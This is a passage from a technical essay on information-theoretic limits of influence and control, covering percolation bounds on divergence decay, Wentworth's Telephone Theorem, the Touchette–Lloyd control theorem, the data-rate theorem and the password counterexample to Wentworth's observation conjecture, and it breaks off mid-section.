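Influence usually travels by more than one path. The planner might email both the caterer and the hall's manager, who each tell the driver. Polyanskiy and Wu bound the surviving fraction for any network of this kind, using a method they trace to a 1999 study of noisy circuits by William Evans and Leonard Schulman.

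The network can be drawn as a causal graph that starts from a source X. Every other node v has a coefficient η_v for the step from all of its direct causes together to v. If we delete each of these nodes independently with probability 1 − η_v, the chance that an unbroken path still connects the source to the target nodes is an upper bound on the fraction of the divergence that reaches them. Physicists call this kind of random deletion site percolation.

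The proof removes one node at a time. It uses an equivalent definition of the KL coefficient as the largest possible value of I(U;Y)/I(U;X), where U is any variable that affects Y only through X. Let W be the last of the target nodes, let V be the others, and let A be the direct causes of W that are not in V.

1. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(U; V, W) = I(U; V) + I(U; W | V).
2. Once V is known, W can carry information about U only through A, so I(U; W | V) ≤ η_W I(U; A | V).
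3. Putting these together, I(U; V, W) ≤ (1 − η_W) I(U; V) + η_W I(U; V, A).

Line 3 matches the random deletion. Node W is deleted with probability 1 − η_W, leaving only V, and stays with probability η_W, in which case it is as good as having all of its direct causes. The chance of an unbroken path follows the same rule, but with equality instead of an inequality. Repeating the argument leads back to the source, where the surviving fraction and the chance of a path are both 1.

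For a single path, the bound is the product of the coefficients. For two parallel nodes with the same coefficient η, it is 2η − η², because the connection breaks only if both vanish. If each node flips a bit with probability 0.1, the bound rises from 0.64 for one node to 0.87 for two. Evans and Schulman originally added up the contributions of all the paths, which gives 2η, or 1.28 here. That is above 1, so it sets no limit.

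Over longer distances, extra routes help little if they stay separate. They help far more if each node can draw on all the routes at the previous step:

| Arrangement of ten steps, each flipping bits with probability 0.1 | Upper bound on the surviving fraction |
|---|---|
| One path | 1.2% |
| Two separate paths | 2.3% |
| Three separate paths | 3.4% |
| Three paths, with every node reading all three nodes before it | 62% |

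In the last arrangement, the connection breaks only if all three nodes at the same step disappear, which happens with probability 0.36³, or about 4.7%. The chance that the connection lasts ten steps is therefore 0.953¹⁰, or about 62%.

### Repetition and error correction

The percolation bound is an upper limit, so a network may preserve much less. Suppose three cross-connected paths use a simple voting scheme, in which every node takes the majority of the three bits before it and then suffers a flip with probability 0.1. The majority changes only if at least two of the three bits flip, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028. Over ten steps, the majority therefore behaves like a single bit that flips with probability 0.028 at each step instead of 0.1, and the coefficient is (1 − 0.056)²⁰, or about 32%. With nine copies of the bit instead of three, the majority changes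 about once in 1,100 steps, and the coefficient after ten steps is about 96%.

Polyanskiy and Wu calculate how quickly the coefficient approaches 1 as a sender uses more copies of the channel for a single step. With n copies, the gap between the coefficient and 1 is roughly (4δ(1 − δ))^(n/2), apart from factors that change more slowly. When the flip probability δ is 0.1, each additional copy multiplies the gap by about 0.6. The number of copies needed at each step to preserve an effect therefore grows only logarithmically with the length of the chain.

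Repetition uses a lot of capacity to preserve each bit. With nine copies per bit, 1,000 uses of the flipping channel carry 111 bits. The channel's capacity is 0.53 bits per use, so a good error-correcting code can send about 530 bits through the same 1,000 uses with very few errors. Polyanskiy and Wu show that this is close to the most that can get through over long blocks. Nearly all of what the sender puts in can survive if it stays below 0.53 bits per use, and any excess is lost.

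All of this is consistent with the chain theorem, because voting reduces losses at later steps but can't restore a bit that is already lost. As with the caterer, the voters or decoders must be present under both distributions, and any that the optimiser has to build must be included in the layers.

### Slow fading without a coefficient below 1

A coefficient of 1 means no fixed percentage is certain to disappear at each step, but the effect may still fade. In *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2014) studied a message passing through a line of n relays. Each relay receives a signal with normally distributed noise added and may transmit any function of what it received, subject to a power limit.

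If the limit applies to every transmission, the coefficient is below 1 and the information decays exponentially with the number of relays. If it applies only to the average, the coefficient is exactly 1, because a relay can stay silent almost all the time and occasionally transmit an enormous signal. The long silences keep the average power low, and the noise almost never turns a large positive signal into a negative one, so the difference between them is nearly all preserved.

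The information still tends to zero, because the stronger the signals are, the less often the relay can afford them. Polyanskiy and Wu found that the mutual information between the original message and the last relay's output falls at least as fast as

log log n / log n

up to a constant factor, and that well-chosen relays achieve this rate when the message is a normally distributed number. The decline is extremely slow. With natural logarithms, the expression is about 0.19 for a million relays and 0.12 for a trillion.

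The same calculation applies to a chain of controllers that try to keep a final quantity correlated with an initial one despite noise at every stage. With the best linear controllers, whose outputs are proportional to their inputs, the correlation shrinks exponentially. With the best non-linear controllers, it shrinks only as the square root of the relay rate. How long steering lasts can therefore depend on how the intermediate steps use their power, even when the noise and average power are fixed.

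To handle such cases, Polyanskiy and Wu replaced the single coefficient with a curve that gives the largest possible total variation after a step for each value before it. *Doeblin Curves* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from pairs of distributions to larger collections. It starts from the Doeblin coefficient, the amount of output probability that all starting states share. For the flipping channel this is 0.2, because the step is equivalent to replacing the bit with a fair coin toss 20% of the time. When the starting states can be arbitrarily far apart, the coefficient can be zero, in which case it doesn't guarantee any loss, but the curve can still guarantee some. Lee and colleagues used their curves to bound errors in noisy circuits and in noisy learning algorithms whose parameters can be arbitrarily large.

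### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* concerns what is left in the limit of infinitely many layers. Its slogan is that information that isn't perfectly conserved is completely lost. The mutual information between the first message and the nth can't rise from layer to layer or go below zero. If it starts finite, it must therefore approach a limit, and near that limit each step can lose almost nothing. So whatever survives a very long chain must pass through the later steps almost perfectly. The same reasoning applies to an optimiser's bits, because D(Mᵢ) can't rise or go below zero either.

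Wentworth then showed that a step conserves information perfectly only if a deterministic constraint carries it. This means that some function of one layer always equals some function of the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

In the game of telephone, the length of the message might be conserved if every player garbles the words but passes on the length correctly. In a sealed box of gas, the conserved quantities include the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. In Wentworth's account, these are the quantities that matter for predictions far ahead, and all other information about the molecules is eventually lost.

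Rudolf Ahlswede and Péter Gács identified these constraints for a single step in 1976. They proved that, with finitely many states and a fixed reference, the KL coefficient is below 1 exactly when a certain graph is connected. The graph has a point for every possible old state and every possible new state, and a line joins an old state to a new one if the step can lead from the first to the second. If some function of the old state always equals some function of the new state, their shared value can't change along any line, so on a connected graph it is the same everywhere and carries no information.

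Suppose a caterer takes orders for four dishes over a bad telephone line, and each dish can sound like its neighbours on the menu. The graph is connected, so any reference that gives all four dishes some probability has a coefficient below 1. If instead the first two dishes are soups, the last two are pies, and soup never sounds like pie, the graph splits into two parts. The choice between soup and pie then survives in full, but it lasts over a long chain only if every later step also keeps the two apart.

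This view is too strong for chains whose steps become more reliable. If the first step flips a bit with probability 0.1, the second with probability 0.01, the third with probability 0.001 and so on, every step is imperfect. But the product of the factors (1 − 2δ)², where δ is the flip probability at each step, converges to about 0.61, so up to 61% of a small divergence survives however long the chain is. All of the divergence eventually disappears if the flip probability stays between some fixed positive amount and one half.

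Wentworth called this possibility the big loophole and illustrated it with pieces of string. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, throwing away the old strings every time. Each cut adds an independent error with variance σ². The average length in generation k differs from the average in the generation before by the mean of 2ᵏ errors, which has variance σ²/2ᵏ. The total variance after n generations is

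σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

which never exceeds σ². Even after infinitely many generations, the strings together reveal the original length as accurately as one measurement with a single cut's error. With only one string per generation, the variance would be nσ² and would grow without limit. No exact constraint connects any two generations of strings, but the averages agree ever more closely.

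Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) describe Wentworth's wider programme in *Natural Abstractions*, and Chan wrote a formal proof of the theorem for that programme. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they argue that people read too much into the theorem. The function fₙ is the probability distribution of the first message given the nth, so it need not be a short or intelligible summary. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect summaries with few dimensions, but it also holds for chains that preserve everything. One of Wentworth's readers went further and called the mathematics close to a tautology, since it amounts to observing that a chain can't keep losing information for ever.

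That criticism of the theorem's content is fair, though the link to deterministic constraints does show where to look for lasting effects. A more practical weakness is that the theorem gives no rate. Jenner and colleagues suspect that the interesting summaries appear after finitely many steps, where a theorem about the infinite limit is of little use. Contraction coefficients do apply there, and they show, for instance, that ten noisy copies are enough to remove nearly 99% of a bit's divergence and that voting among nine copies prevents most of the loss.

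### Reversible and chaotic dynamics

Reversible dynamics lose no bits. If every state leads to exactly one next state, and no two states lead to the same one, each step only relabels the states. The probabilities move with the labels, so the ratios P(x)/Q(x) and the divergence stay the same. For example, putting a pack of 52 cards into one chosen order takes about 226 bits when the reference is a random order. A machine that then rearranges the pack in the same way every time preserves all 226 bits, however complicated the rearrangement, while a person who shuffles at random gradually destroys them.

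This remains true when the dynamics are chaotic (small differences grow into large ones), because chaos scrambles an effect but doesn't erase it. Suppose an optimiser always sets bit A to 1 and bit B is a fair coin, while under the reference both are fair coins. A reversible step leaves B alone and replaces A with 1 if A and B differed and 0 if they matched. Each bit on its own is now a fair coin under both distributions, so neither has any divergence. But the new A is always the opposite of B when the optimiser acts, and only half the time under the reference, so the distributions over the pair still diverge by one bit.

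The same thing happens in a gas, where an early effect spreads into relations among so many molecules that no practical measurement could find it. Someone who records only the temperature and pressure loses bits by lumping together a vast number of molecular states. Bits also disappear if real randomness enters the motion. Wentworth's gas loses information this way, because chaos rapidly amplifies quantum uncertainty, which a perfectly reversible model does not include.

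Jenner and colleagues describe a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has to track the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise quickly washes out any effects of the hairs that the mouse could predict. If the underlying physics were reversible and the layer were a snapshot of everything in the room, the layer would still contain all the information from each hair. The mouse's own position is a small part of that snapshot and need contain almost none of that information.

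## The view that each observed bit buys at most one bit of control

A mouse that runs from a cat watches it, so the mouse's movements depend on where the cat is. The chain theorem doesn't cover this case, for the same reason it doesn't cover a planner who checks the weather forecast. A separate limit on observation applies when the aim is to make an uncertain state more predictable. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit more of the system's entropy than it could have removed without looking. They described feedback control as "essentially a zero sum game".

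### Blind and sighted control

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. The dynamics are the fixed probabilities P(y|x,a) of each final state given the starting state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A blind policy gives each action the same probability whatever the starting state, while a sighted policy may let the probabilities depend on that state. Setting a hand brake and walking away is a blind policy, and a thermostat follows a sighted one. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. The terms "blind" and "sighted" come from a guide to the theorem by Alfred Harwood of Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents.

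The controller's achievement is the fall in the state's entropy H, the measure of how widely the probability is spread:

ΔH = H(X) − H(Y)

The proof also uses conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action:

H(X|A) = Σ P(a) H(X|A = a)

The mutual information between the state X and the action A is the difference between two entropies, I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A). If the thermostat has switched the heating on, the room is probably cold, so the action carries information about the state. Under a blind policy, I(X;A) is zero.

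The theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

where ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, takes three lines:

1. H(Y|A = a) ≥ H(X|A = a) − ΔH_blind, for every action a
2. H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind
3. H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(Y|A) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + ΔH_blind = I(X;A) + ΔH_blind

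Line 1 holds because, when a sighted policy takes a particular action a, the starting states have the distribution P(x|a). A blind policy that always takes action a and starts from P(x|a) would give the same results, so the blind limit applies. Line 2 is the average of line 1 over all actions. Line 3 holds because knowing the action cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the final state.

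The distribution in line 1 is P(x|a), which can be very different from the original P(x), so ΔH_blind has to be the maximum over all starting distributions. We don't need to search over random blind policies as well, because mixing actions can only add uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd proved that some fixed action always does at least as well as any mixture.

Their simplest example is a logic gate that either leaves a bit alone or flips it. A lamp with a push switch works the same way. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can press the switch or leave it. Without looking, the controller cannot reduce the entropy below 1 bit, because pressing the switch only swaps the two states. A controller who can see the lamp presses the switch only when it is on, so the lamp always ends up off. One bit of observation has removed one bit of entropy, so the limit is attainable.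 If there were a separate "off" button, the controller could press it without looking, and that one-bit reduction would count as part of ΔH_blind.

A faulty sensor reduces the gain. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, and the controller misreads it 11% of the time, as Ben did with Anna's coin. The reading then provides half a bit of information, and the controller removes half a bit of entropy. If the lamp instead starts on 20% of the time, the same sensor provides 0.34 bits but the controller removes only 0.22. Touchette and Lloyd found that this controller reaches the limit only when the sensor is perfect (or always wrong, which is just as informative) or when both starting states are equally likely.

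The reduction in uncertainty also depends on how the controller uses a reading. Suppose an object's position has a normally distributed error with variance P, and the sensor adds noise with variance N. If the controller moves the object back by the full reading, the remaining error is just the sensor's noise. When P and N are equal, this leaves the position as uncertain as before, although the reading contained half a bit of information. Moving the object back by half the reading instead cuts the error variance to P/2, which reduces the uncertainty by half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

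Touchette and Lloyd also connected the result with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches the molecules of a gas and uses what it sees to lower the gas's entropy. Their limit means each bit the demon observes lets it convert at most kT ln 2 more heat into work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

### A game with five-bit strings

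Harwood illustrated the theorem with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to minimise the output's entropy.

A player who sees nothing can barely reduce the entropy from its initial 5 bits. If the player always enters 11111, the output is 00000 whenever the computer picked either 00000 or 11111, so 00000 has probability 2/32, 30 other strings have probability 1/32 each, and the entropy is 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with 1s. With k digits visible, for k up to 4, this strategy produces 2ᵏ different guesses, and each guess turns one more string into 00000. The probability of 00000 is therefore (2ᵏ + 1)/32, and the other 31 − 2ᵏ possible outputs each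 have probability 1/32.

| Digits seen | Final entropy (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Limit from the theorem (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The last column uses a blind term of 1 bit, which takes a short calculation. Suppose a blind player always enters 11111, and let r be the probability that the computer's string is either 00000 or 11111. As before, h(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. The starting entropy has three parts: h(r) for whether the string belongs to this pair, r times the entropy within the pair, and 1 − r times the entropy among the other 30 strings. The game merges the two strings of the pair into one output and changes nothing else, so only the middle part disappears:

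ΔH = r × H(pair)

This reduction is never more than 1 bit, and it equals 1 bit when the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal chances. By symmetry, any other fixed guess except 00000 gives the same maximum, and a guess of 00000 changes nothing. In the actual game, r is 2/32, which gives the reduction of 0.06 bits in the first row.

The limit is therefore loose in every row. It is based on a starting distribution that makes guessing easy for the blind player, which the real game doesn't have. It also applies only to the total reduction, not to the amount each further digit adds. The fifth digit alone adds 2.83 bits, and in Wentworth's password example a small observation adds far more.

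The theorem cannot be tightened by calculating the blind term from the actual starting distribution, as a harsher version of the game shows. In this version, the computer outputs a random string other than 00000 if the guess is wrong. The blind term, maximised over all starting distributions, is then 0. This is because, if a fixed guess is right with probability q, the output has entropy h(q) + (1 − q) log₂ 31, and no starting distribution with that value of q has more entropy.

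Suppose the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1. A player who sees the first four digits always wins, so the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0. A blind player does best by entering a string that ends in 0, which is always wrong. The output is then equally likely to be any of 31 strings, so the entropy rises by 0.95 bits. If the blind term were −0.95, the theorem would limit the player who sees the digits to a reduction of 4 − 0.95, or 3.05 bits, but this player achieves 4. With the proper blind term of 0, the limit is 4 bits.

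### Control as evidence of information

Rearranging the theorem gives a lower limit on what a controller knows:

I(X;A) ≥ ΔH − ΔH_blind

If a policy reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, its actions must carry information about the state. This interests agent theorists, who want to know when successful behaviour implies that a system has some internal representation of its surroundings.

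Harwood's guide compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without responding to it, so their effect belongs to the blind term. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play its inverse. Their output has high mutual information with the noise, and they reduce noise more with the cancelling on than off. An observer who knew the limit for passive devices could infer from the extra reduction that something in the headphones was tracking the sound.

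This inference is valid but often weak. In the original five-digit game, the player who sees four digits reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits. An observer who subtracts the blind term of 1 bit can conclude only that the guesses carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, although they carry 4. If the player sees three digits or fewer, the observer can conclude nothing.

There are several ways to get a better estimate. An observer who can see the player's guesses as well as the outputs can stop the proof at line 2, which gives

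I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y|A) − ΔH_blind

For the player who sees four digits, H(Y|A) is about 0.94 bits, because the guess usually leaves two equally likely outputs. This raises the lower limit to 3.06 bits. An observer who sees only the outputs can instead change the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always wins and removes 4 bits of entropy, so the lower limit is 3 bits. In the harsher game, where the blind term is 0, the lower limit is the full 4 bits. A difficult environment therefore raises the lower limit, because the environment itself contributes less to the player's success.

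Information doesn't guarantee control. A player could see all five digits and always enter the opposite of each one. The guesses would share 5 bits with the computer's string but never match it, so the entropy would stay at 5 bits. A large fall in entropy also doesn't prove control if the dynamics would have caused it anyway. For example, the entropy falls by 5 bits if the computer outputs 00000 whatever the player enters.

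Having mutual information with the environment is also much weaker than having a model of it. Prescription glasses carry information about the wearer's eyes, but only because an optician measured them. The theorem doesn't show whether the controller or its maker did the observing, or whether the controller does anything with the information beyond reacting to it. It also concerns only the environment's current state, whereas a model usually includes the rules by which one state leads to another.

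Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, studied an environment's transition rules instead. The environment has n states and m actions, and an outsider initially considers all transition probabilities equally plausible. If the outsider then sees a deterministic policy that is optimal for some reward that isn't the same in every state, the policy conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment, which is the entropy of a choice among mⁿ equally likely policies. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits.

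In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that any agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The model must become more accurate as the agent's performance improves or its goals become more complex. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem requires much less, only one observed fall in entropy, and its conclusion is correspondingly weaker.

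### Replacing entropy with a goal

Low entropy is an odd target for most agents. A thermostat that held a room at exactly 50°C would do as well by this measure as one that held it at 20°C. Dovetail's advertisement for researchers, *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, listed two possible projects to extend the theorem, one to cover several time steps and the other to measure the change in utility instead of entropy.

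The obvious version of the bound for utility is true but useless. Expected utility is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so no policy can gain more than the best single pair. A blind policy achieves this gain if it always takes that pair's action and the starting distribution always supplies that pair's state. The blind term is therefore already at least as large as any sighted policy's gain, however much information that policy has. In the five-digit game, suppose an output of 00000 is worth 1 and any other output is worth 0. A blind player who always enters 11111, against a computer that always picks 11111, gains 1, and nobody can gain more. Entropy doesn't have this problem because it isn't an average of values that belong to individual states.

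KL divergence escapes it too. The three-line proof still works if we replace the fall in entropy with the rise in divergence from any fixed reference distribution Q:

D(Y‖Q) − D(X‖Q) ≤ max_blind + I(X;A)

Here max_blind is the largest rise that a blind policy can produce from any starting distribution. The entropy version is the special case in which Q is uniform. This measures how far a controller has moved the state from a reference, but not whether the controller has moved it towards anything in particular.

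In August 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a version for controllers that have a goal. The goal is a distribution G over outcomes. For each starting state x, a policy π produces a distribution of outcomes, and its loss is the average divergence of the goal from that distribution:

L(π) = Σ P(x) D( G ‖ P_π(Y|x) )

The loss is zero when the policy produces exactly the goal distribution from every starting state. If L_blind is the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve, the main inequality is

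L_blind − L(π) ≤ I(X;A) + c √L(π)

where c depends on the probabilities of the starting states. Apart from the last term, this has the same form as the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. An important difference is that L_blind uses the actual starting distribution, so a blind policy gets no credit for what it could do in an easier environment.

A short calculation shows where the extra term comes from. Compare the sighted policy with a blurred copy, a blind policy that takes each action equally often overall but ignores the state. For a given starting state, let p be the distribution of outcomes under the sighted policy and q the distribution under the blurred one. The difference between their losses is

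Σ G log₂(p/q) = D(p‖q) + Σ (G − p) log₂(p/q)

I(X;A) is the average divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The dynamics turn actions into outcomes in the same way for both policies, so by the data-processing inequality, the average of D(p‖q) over starting states is at most I(X;A). The remaining sum depends on how far p is from the goal. It is zero when the policy meets the goal exactly, and the inequality then becomes L_blind ≤ I(X;A).

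Suppose it rains half the time and an agent has to go out to finish a task. It can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. In either weather, the goal is to be outside and suitably equipped. A blind agent can do no better than toss a coin to decide about the umbrella, which gives it a loss of 1 bit. An agent that always goes out and makes the right choice about the umbrella 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.01 bits. The extra sum is then 0.07 bits, so the agent's actions must carry at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather, which is almost exactly the amount they do carry.

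The Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not imply that the agent here knows anything about the weather. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the agent's outcome has 0.08, so the agent has removed 0.92 bits. But a blind agent that always stays at home is certain to fail, so it removes the whole bit.

Another of the fellow's examples has a service that can break down in six ways, and an agent with five possible repairs that always picks one that works. The arithmetic is easiest if all six faults are equally likely, four of the repairs fix one fault each, and the fifth repair fixes the other two. The best blind policy then tries the fifth repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is

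(4/6) log₂ 6 + (2/6) log₂ 3 ≈ 2.25 bits

Since the agent's own loss is zero, its actions must carry at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault. The older theorem shows only that they carry at least 0.26 bits, which is the difference between the agent's entropy reduction of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and the log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, that a blind policy can remove. The blind policy does this when only five of the six faults ever occur and it always tries the repair for the sixth. The service then always stays broken, which counts as a perfectly predictable result.

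The new blind term is also easier to calculate in general. One can start with a policy that chooses every action equally often, then repeatedly give more weight to actions that make the goal's outcomes more likely. The loss approaches L_blind if, for every starting state, each outcome in the goal is possible under some action. The older blind term requires a search over starting distributions and has no similarly simple recipe.

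### Unstable systems and the data-rate theorem

Many systems become less predictable when nobody intervenes. Touchette and Lloyd examined the logistic map, a standard model of chaos:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

For suitable values of r, small differences between two starting points grow by an average factor of 2^λ at each step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A well-known way to control x is to wait until it comes close to a chosen target, then make small adjustments to r to keep it there. Every available adjustment still stretches small differences, so a blind policy can only add entropy, and the blind term is about −λ. A controller must therefore observe at least λ bits at each step to stop the entropy from rising.

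This also limits how precisely the controller can hold x in place. If the sensor can locate x only to within an interval of width w, the controller can't confine x to an interval narrower than about 2^λ × w. Touchette and Lloyd tested this by simulating about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets. The targets had exponents λ from 0.25 to 0.79 bits, which give limits from 1.19 to 1.73 times the sensor's width. All the simulated intervals were wider than the limit, most of them only slightly. When the sensor's noise was normally distributed, the controller performed clearly worse than the limit for that sensor because it made poor use of the readings.

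These calculations treat each step separately, but a real controller can remember earlier readings. The action at each step may share a lot of information with the state simply because both depend on earlier events. Touchette and Lloyd therefore proposed a version of the limit for continuing control in which every entropy is conditional on the controller's history, so that only new information counts. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes similar limits on the physical entropy of a system under repeated feedback. It also describes a related limit in biology, where the number of signalling events restricts how well a cell can control fluctuations in its number of molecules.

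For linear systems, control engineers have an exact answer that allows for memory, known as the data-rate theorem. Consider someone balancing a broom on one hand, who checks its angle at regular intervals, and suppose that a small tilt doubles between one check and the next. If xₜ is the tilt and uₜ is the correction, then

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ

Keeping the tilt within fixed limits requires at least 1 bit of observation per step. To prove this, suppose the starting tilt could be anywhere in an interval of width 1, and the controller receives R bits per step. After t steps it has received one of at most 2^(Rt) possible sequences of messages, and each sequence leads to a particular series of corrections. For any one series, the final tilt is 2ᵗ times the starting tilt plus a constant. The starting tilts that end up within some interval of width w must therefore lie in an interval of width w/2ᵗ.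 Together, these intervals have to cover all the possible starting tilts, so

2^(Rt) × w/2ᵗ ≥ 1, which means w ≥ 2^((1 − R)t)

If R is less than 1, w grows without limit. At half a bit per step, for example, the possible tilts after 20 steps span an interval at least 1,024 times as wide as the original. No amount of memory or computing power can prevent this, because the bound holds even if the controller can use every message it has received in any way.

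One bit per step is enough if nothing else disturbs the broom. Suppose the tilt is between −1 and 1, and the controller observes only its sign. If the tilt is positive, it doubles to between 0 and 2, and a correction of −1 returns it to between −1 and 1. A correction of +1 does the same for a negative tilt. The controller can repeat this forever, even though it never observes the exact tilt. If random gusts also push the broom, the controller needs somewhat more than 1 bit per step.

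The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives the same figure for a single step. Doubling a continuous quantity adds exactly 1 bit to its entropy, whatever its distribution, and a fixed correction shifts the quantity without changing its entropy. The blind term is therefore −1, so keeping the entropy constant takes at least 1 bit of information about the state.

If the state grows by a factor of g instead of 2, the requirement is log₂ g bits per step. When a system can move in several independent directions, the requirement is the sum of these logarithms over the directions that grow. For example, a system whose state is multiplied by 4, 2 and ½ along three directions at each step needs 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step, because the state shrinks along the third direction without any control.

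## The view that a small observation can unlock much steering

In one example, knowing a 50-bit password gives an optimiser about a million more bits of control. This example refuted Wentworth's 2023 conjecture that an optimiser that observes N more bits can perform at most N more bits of optimisation. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is a similar claim about entropy, and *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes it as one of the few existing results to touch on Wentworth's question.

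### Counting the goals an optimiser can carry out

Wentworth treated optimisation as a kind of communication. The optimiser receives a random goal G, a long string of fair coin tosses. It also observes O, which is independent of the goal, and then takes an action A. The action and the observed state together produce the outcome Y, perhaps with some added noise. The optimiser's score is I(G;Y), the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, under the best policy for choosing actions. We can call this score goal information to distinguish it from the KL divergence used so far.

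Suppose a decorator receives an instruction to paint a room in one of eight colours and always does so. This is worth 3 bits, because anyone who sees the room can tell which of the eight instructions the decorator had. A decorator who owns nothing but white paint scores zero, even if the room would otherwise have stayed bare. Goal information therefore measures how many different results an optimiser can produce on request, and not how unlikely any one result was. It is still an average of KL divergences:

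I(G;Y) = Σ P(g) D( P(Y|g) ‖ P(Y) )

The reference here is the distribution of outcomes averaged over all the goals. One of Wentworth's readers found this measure of optimisation counterintuitive and asked for further reading. Wentworth knew of no good explanation and thought somebody should write one.

For a blind optimiser, the best score is the ordinary capacity of the channel from action to outcome:

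C_blind = max I(A;Y)

This is because the optimiser can take any randomness it needs from an unused part of the goal string, so its action can be treated as a function of the goal. Any information the outcome contains about the goal then comes through the action.

For a sighted optimiser this no longer works, since the same action can serve different goals in different states. Wentworth's remedy was to treat the whole policy as the input. A policy π assigns an action to every possible observation, and

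C_sighted = max I(π;Y)

The conjecture was that the difference between the two capacities is never more than H(O), the entropy of the observation.

Shannon had solved the corresponding communication problem in 1958, for the case where the sender knows the channel's state and the receiver does not. As *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* explains, he placed a device in front of the channel that combines the sender's symbol with the current state to produce the channel's input. The device does the same job as Wentworth's policy. The number of policies grows quickly, reaching 4⁸, or 65,536, with only four actions and eight states. But *Protocol Coding through Reordering of User Resources* (2010) notes that the sender never needs more policies than there are possible outcomes.

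### Where the conjecture is true

The conjecture holds if the noise only shifts the outcome. Suppose an optimiser sets a dial with m positions, and noise Z then turns the dial by a random number of places, so that Y = A + Z, counting round the dial. Let T be whatever the optimiser observes about the noise beforehand. Then

I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;Y|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|G,T) ≤ log₂ m − H(Z|T) = C_blind + I(Z;T)

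The first step holds because the goal is independent of T. The second inequality holds because the outcome has at most log₂ m bits of entropy, and someone who knows the goal and T is no more certain of the outcome than of the noise. The last step uses the dial's capacity without any observation, log₂ m − H(Z). Each observed bit therefore adds at most one bit of steering. Wentworth's starting example, in which the outcome is the exclusive-or of the action and a random bit, is a dial with two positions.

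*On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (2020) studies channels of this kind, in which a helper sees the noise and describes it to the sender at a limited rate. For example, a line that flips 11% of its bits has a capacity of half a bit per use. A compressed list of the coming flips also takes about half a bit per use. With that list, the sender can cancel every flip and send a full bit per use.

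### From Halberstadt's channels to the password

Yair Halberstadt, one of Wentworth's readers, looked for channels where knowing the noise would help more than this. His first suggestion was a channel that deletes either every 11 or every 00. A sender who knows which pair it will delete can use a much simpler code. Wentworth found the example plausible, but couldn't see how to prove that no clever code would do as well without that knowledge.

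Halberstadt then proposed a channel that removes either all the 0s or all the 1s. Alex Mennen argued that observing which digit it removes gains the sender nothing. With ten-digit messages, a sender can convey a number n by sending n 1s and 10 − n 0s, and the receiver can work out n from whichever digits survive. This is very nearly right, except that the receiver can't distinguish n = 0 from n = 10 if nothing arrives. An uninformed sender therefore has at least 10 reliable messages and an informed one has 11, so the observed bit adds at most log₂(11/10), or about 0.14 bits.

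Wentworth repaired the example by making the channel reject whole messages. Suppose the action is a 20-bit number, and the observed bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, decides whether the channel accepts odd or even numbers. Accepted numbers arrive intact, and the rest arrive as 0. An optimiser that sees the bit always picks an accepted number, which leaves 19 bits free for the goal. An optimiser that doesn't see it loses half its messages, so its capacity is only 10 bits. One bit of observation therefore adds 9 bits, and would add more with longer numbers, which was enough to refute the conjecture.

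The password example is more extreme. The action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is 0. A blind guess has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being right, so the capacity is 2⁻⁵⁰ times a million bits, or about a billionth of a bit. An optimiser that has seen the password can transmit all million bits. Wentworth credited Halberstadt's attempts with leading to this answer.

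An optimiser that has seen only part of the password must guess the rest, so every further digit doubles its chance of success and its capacity:

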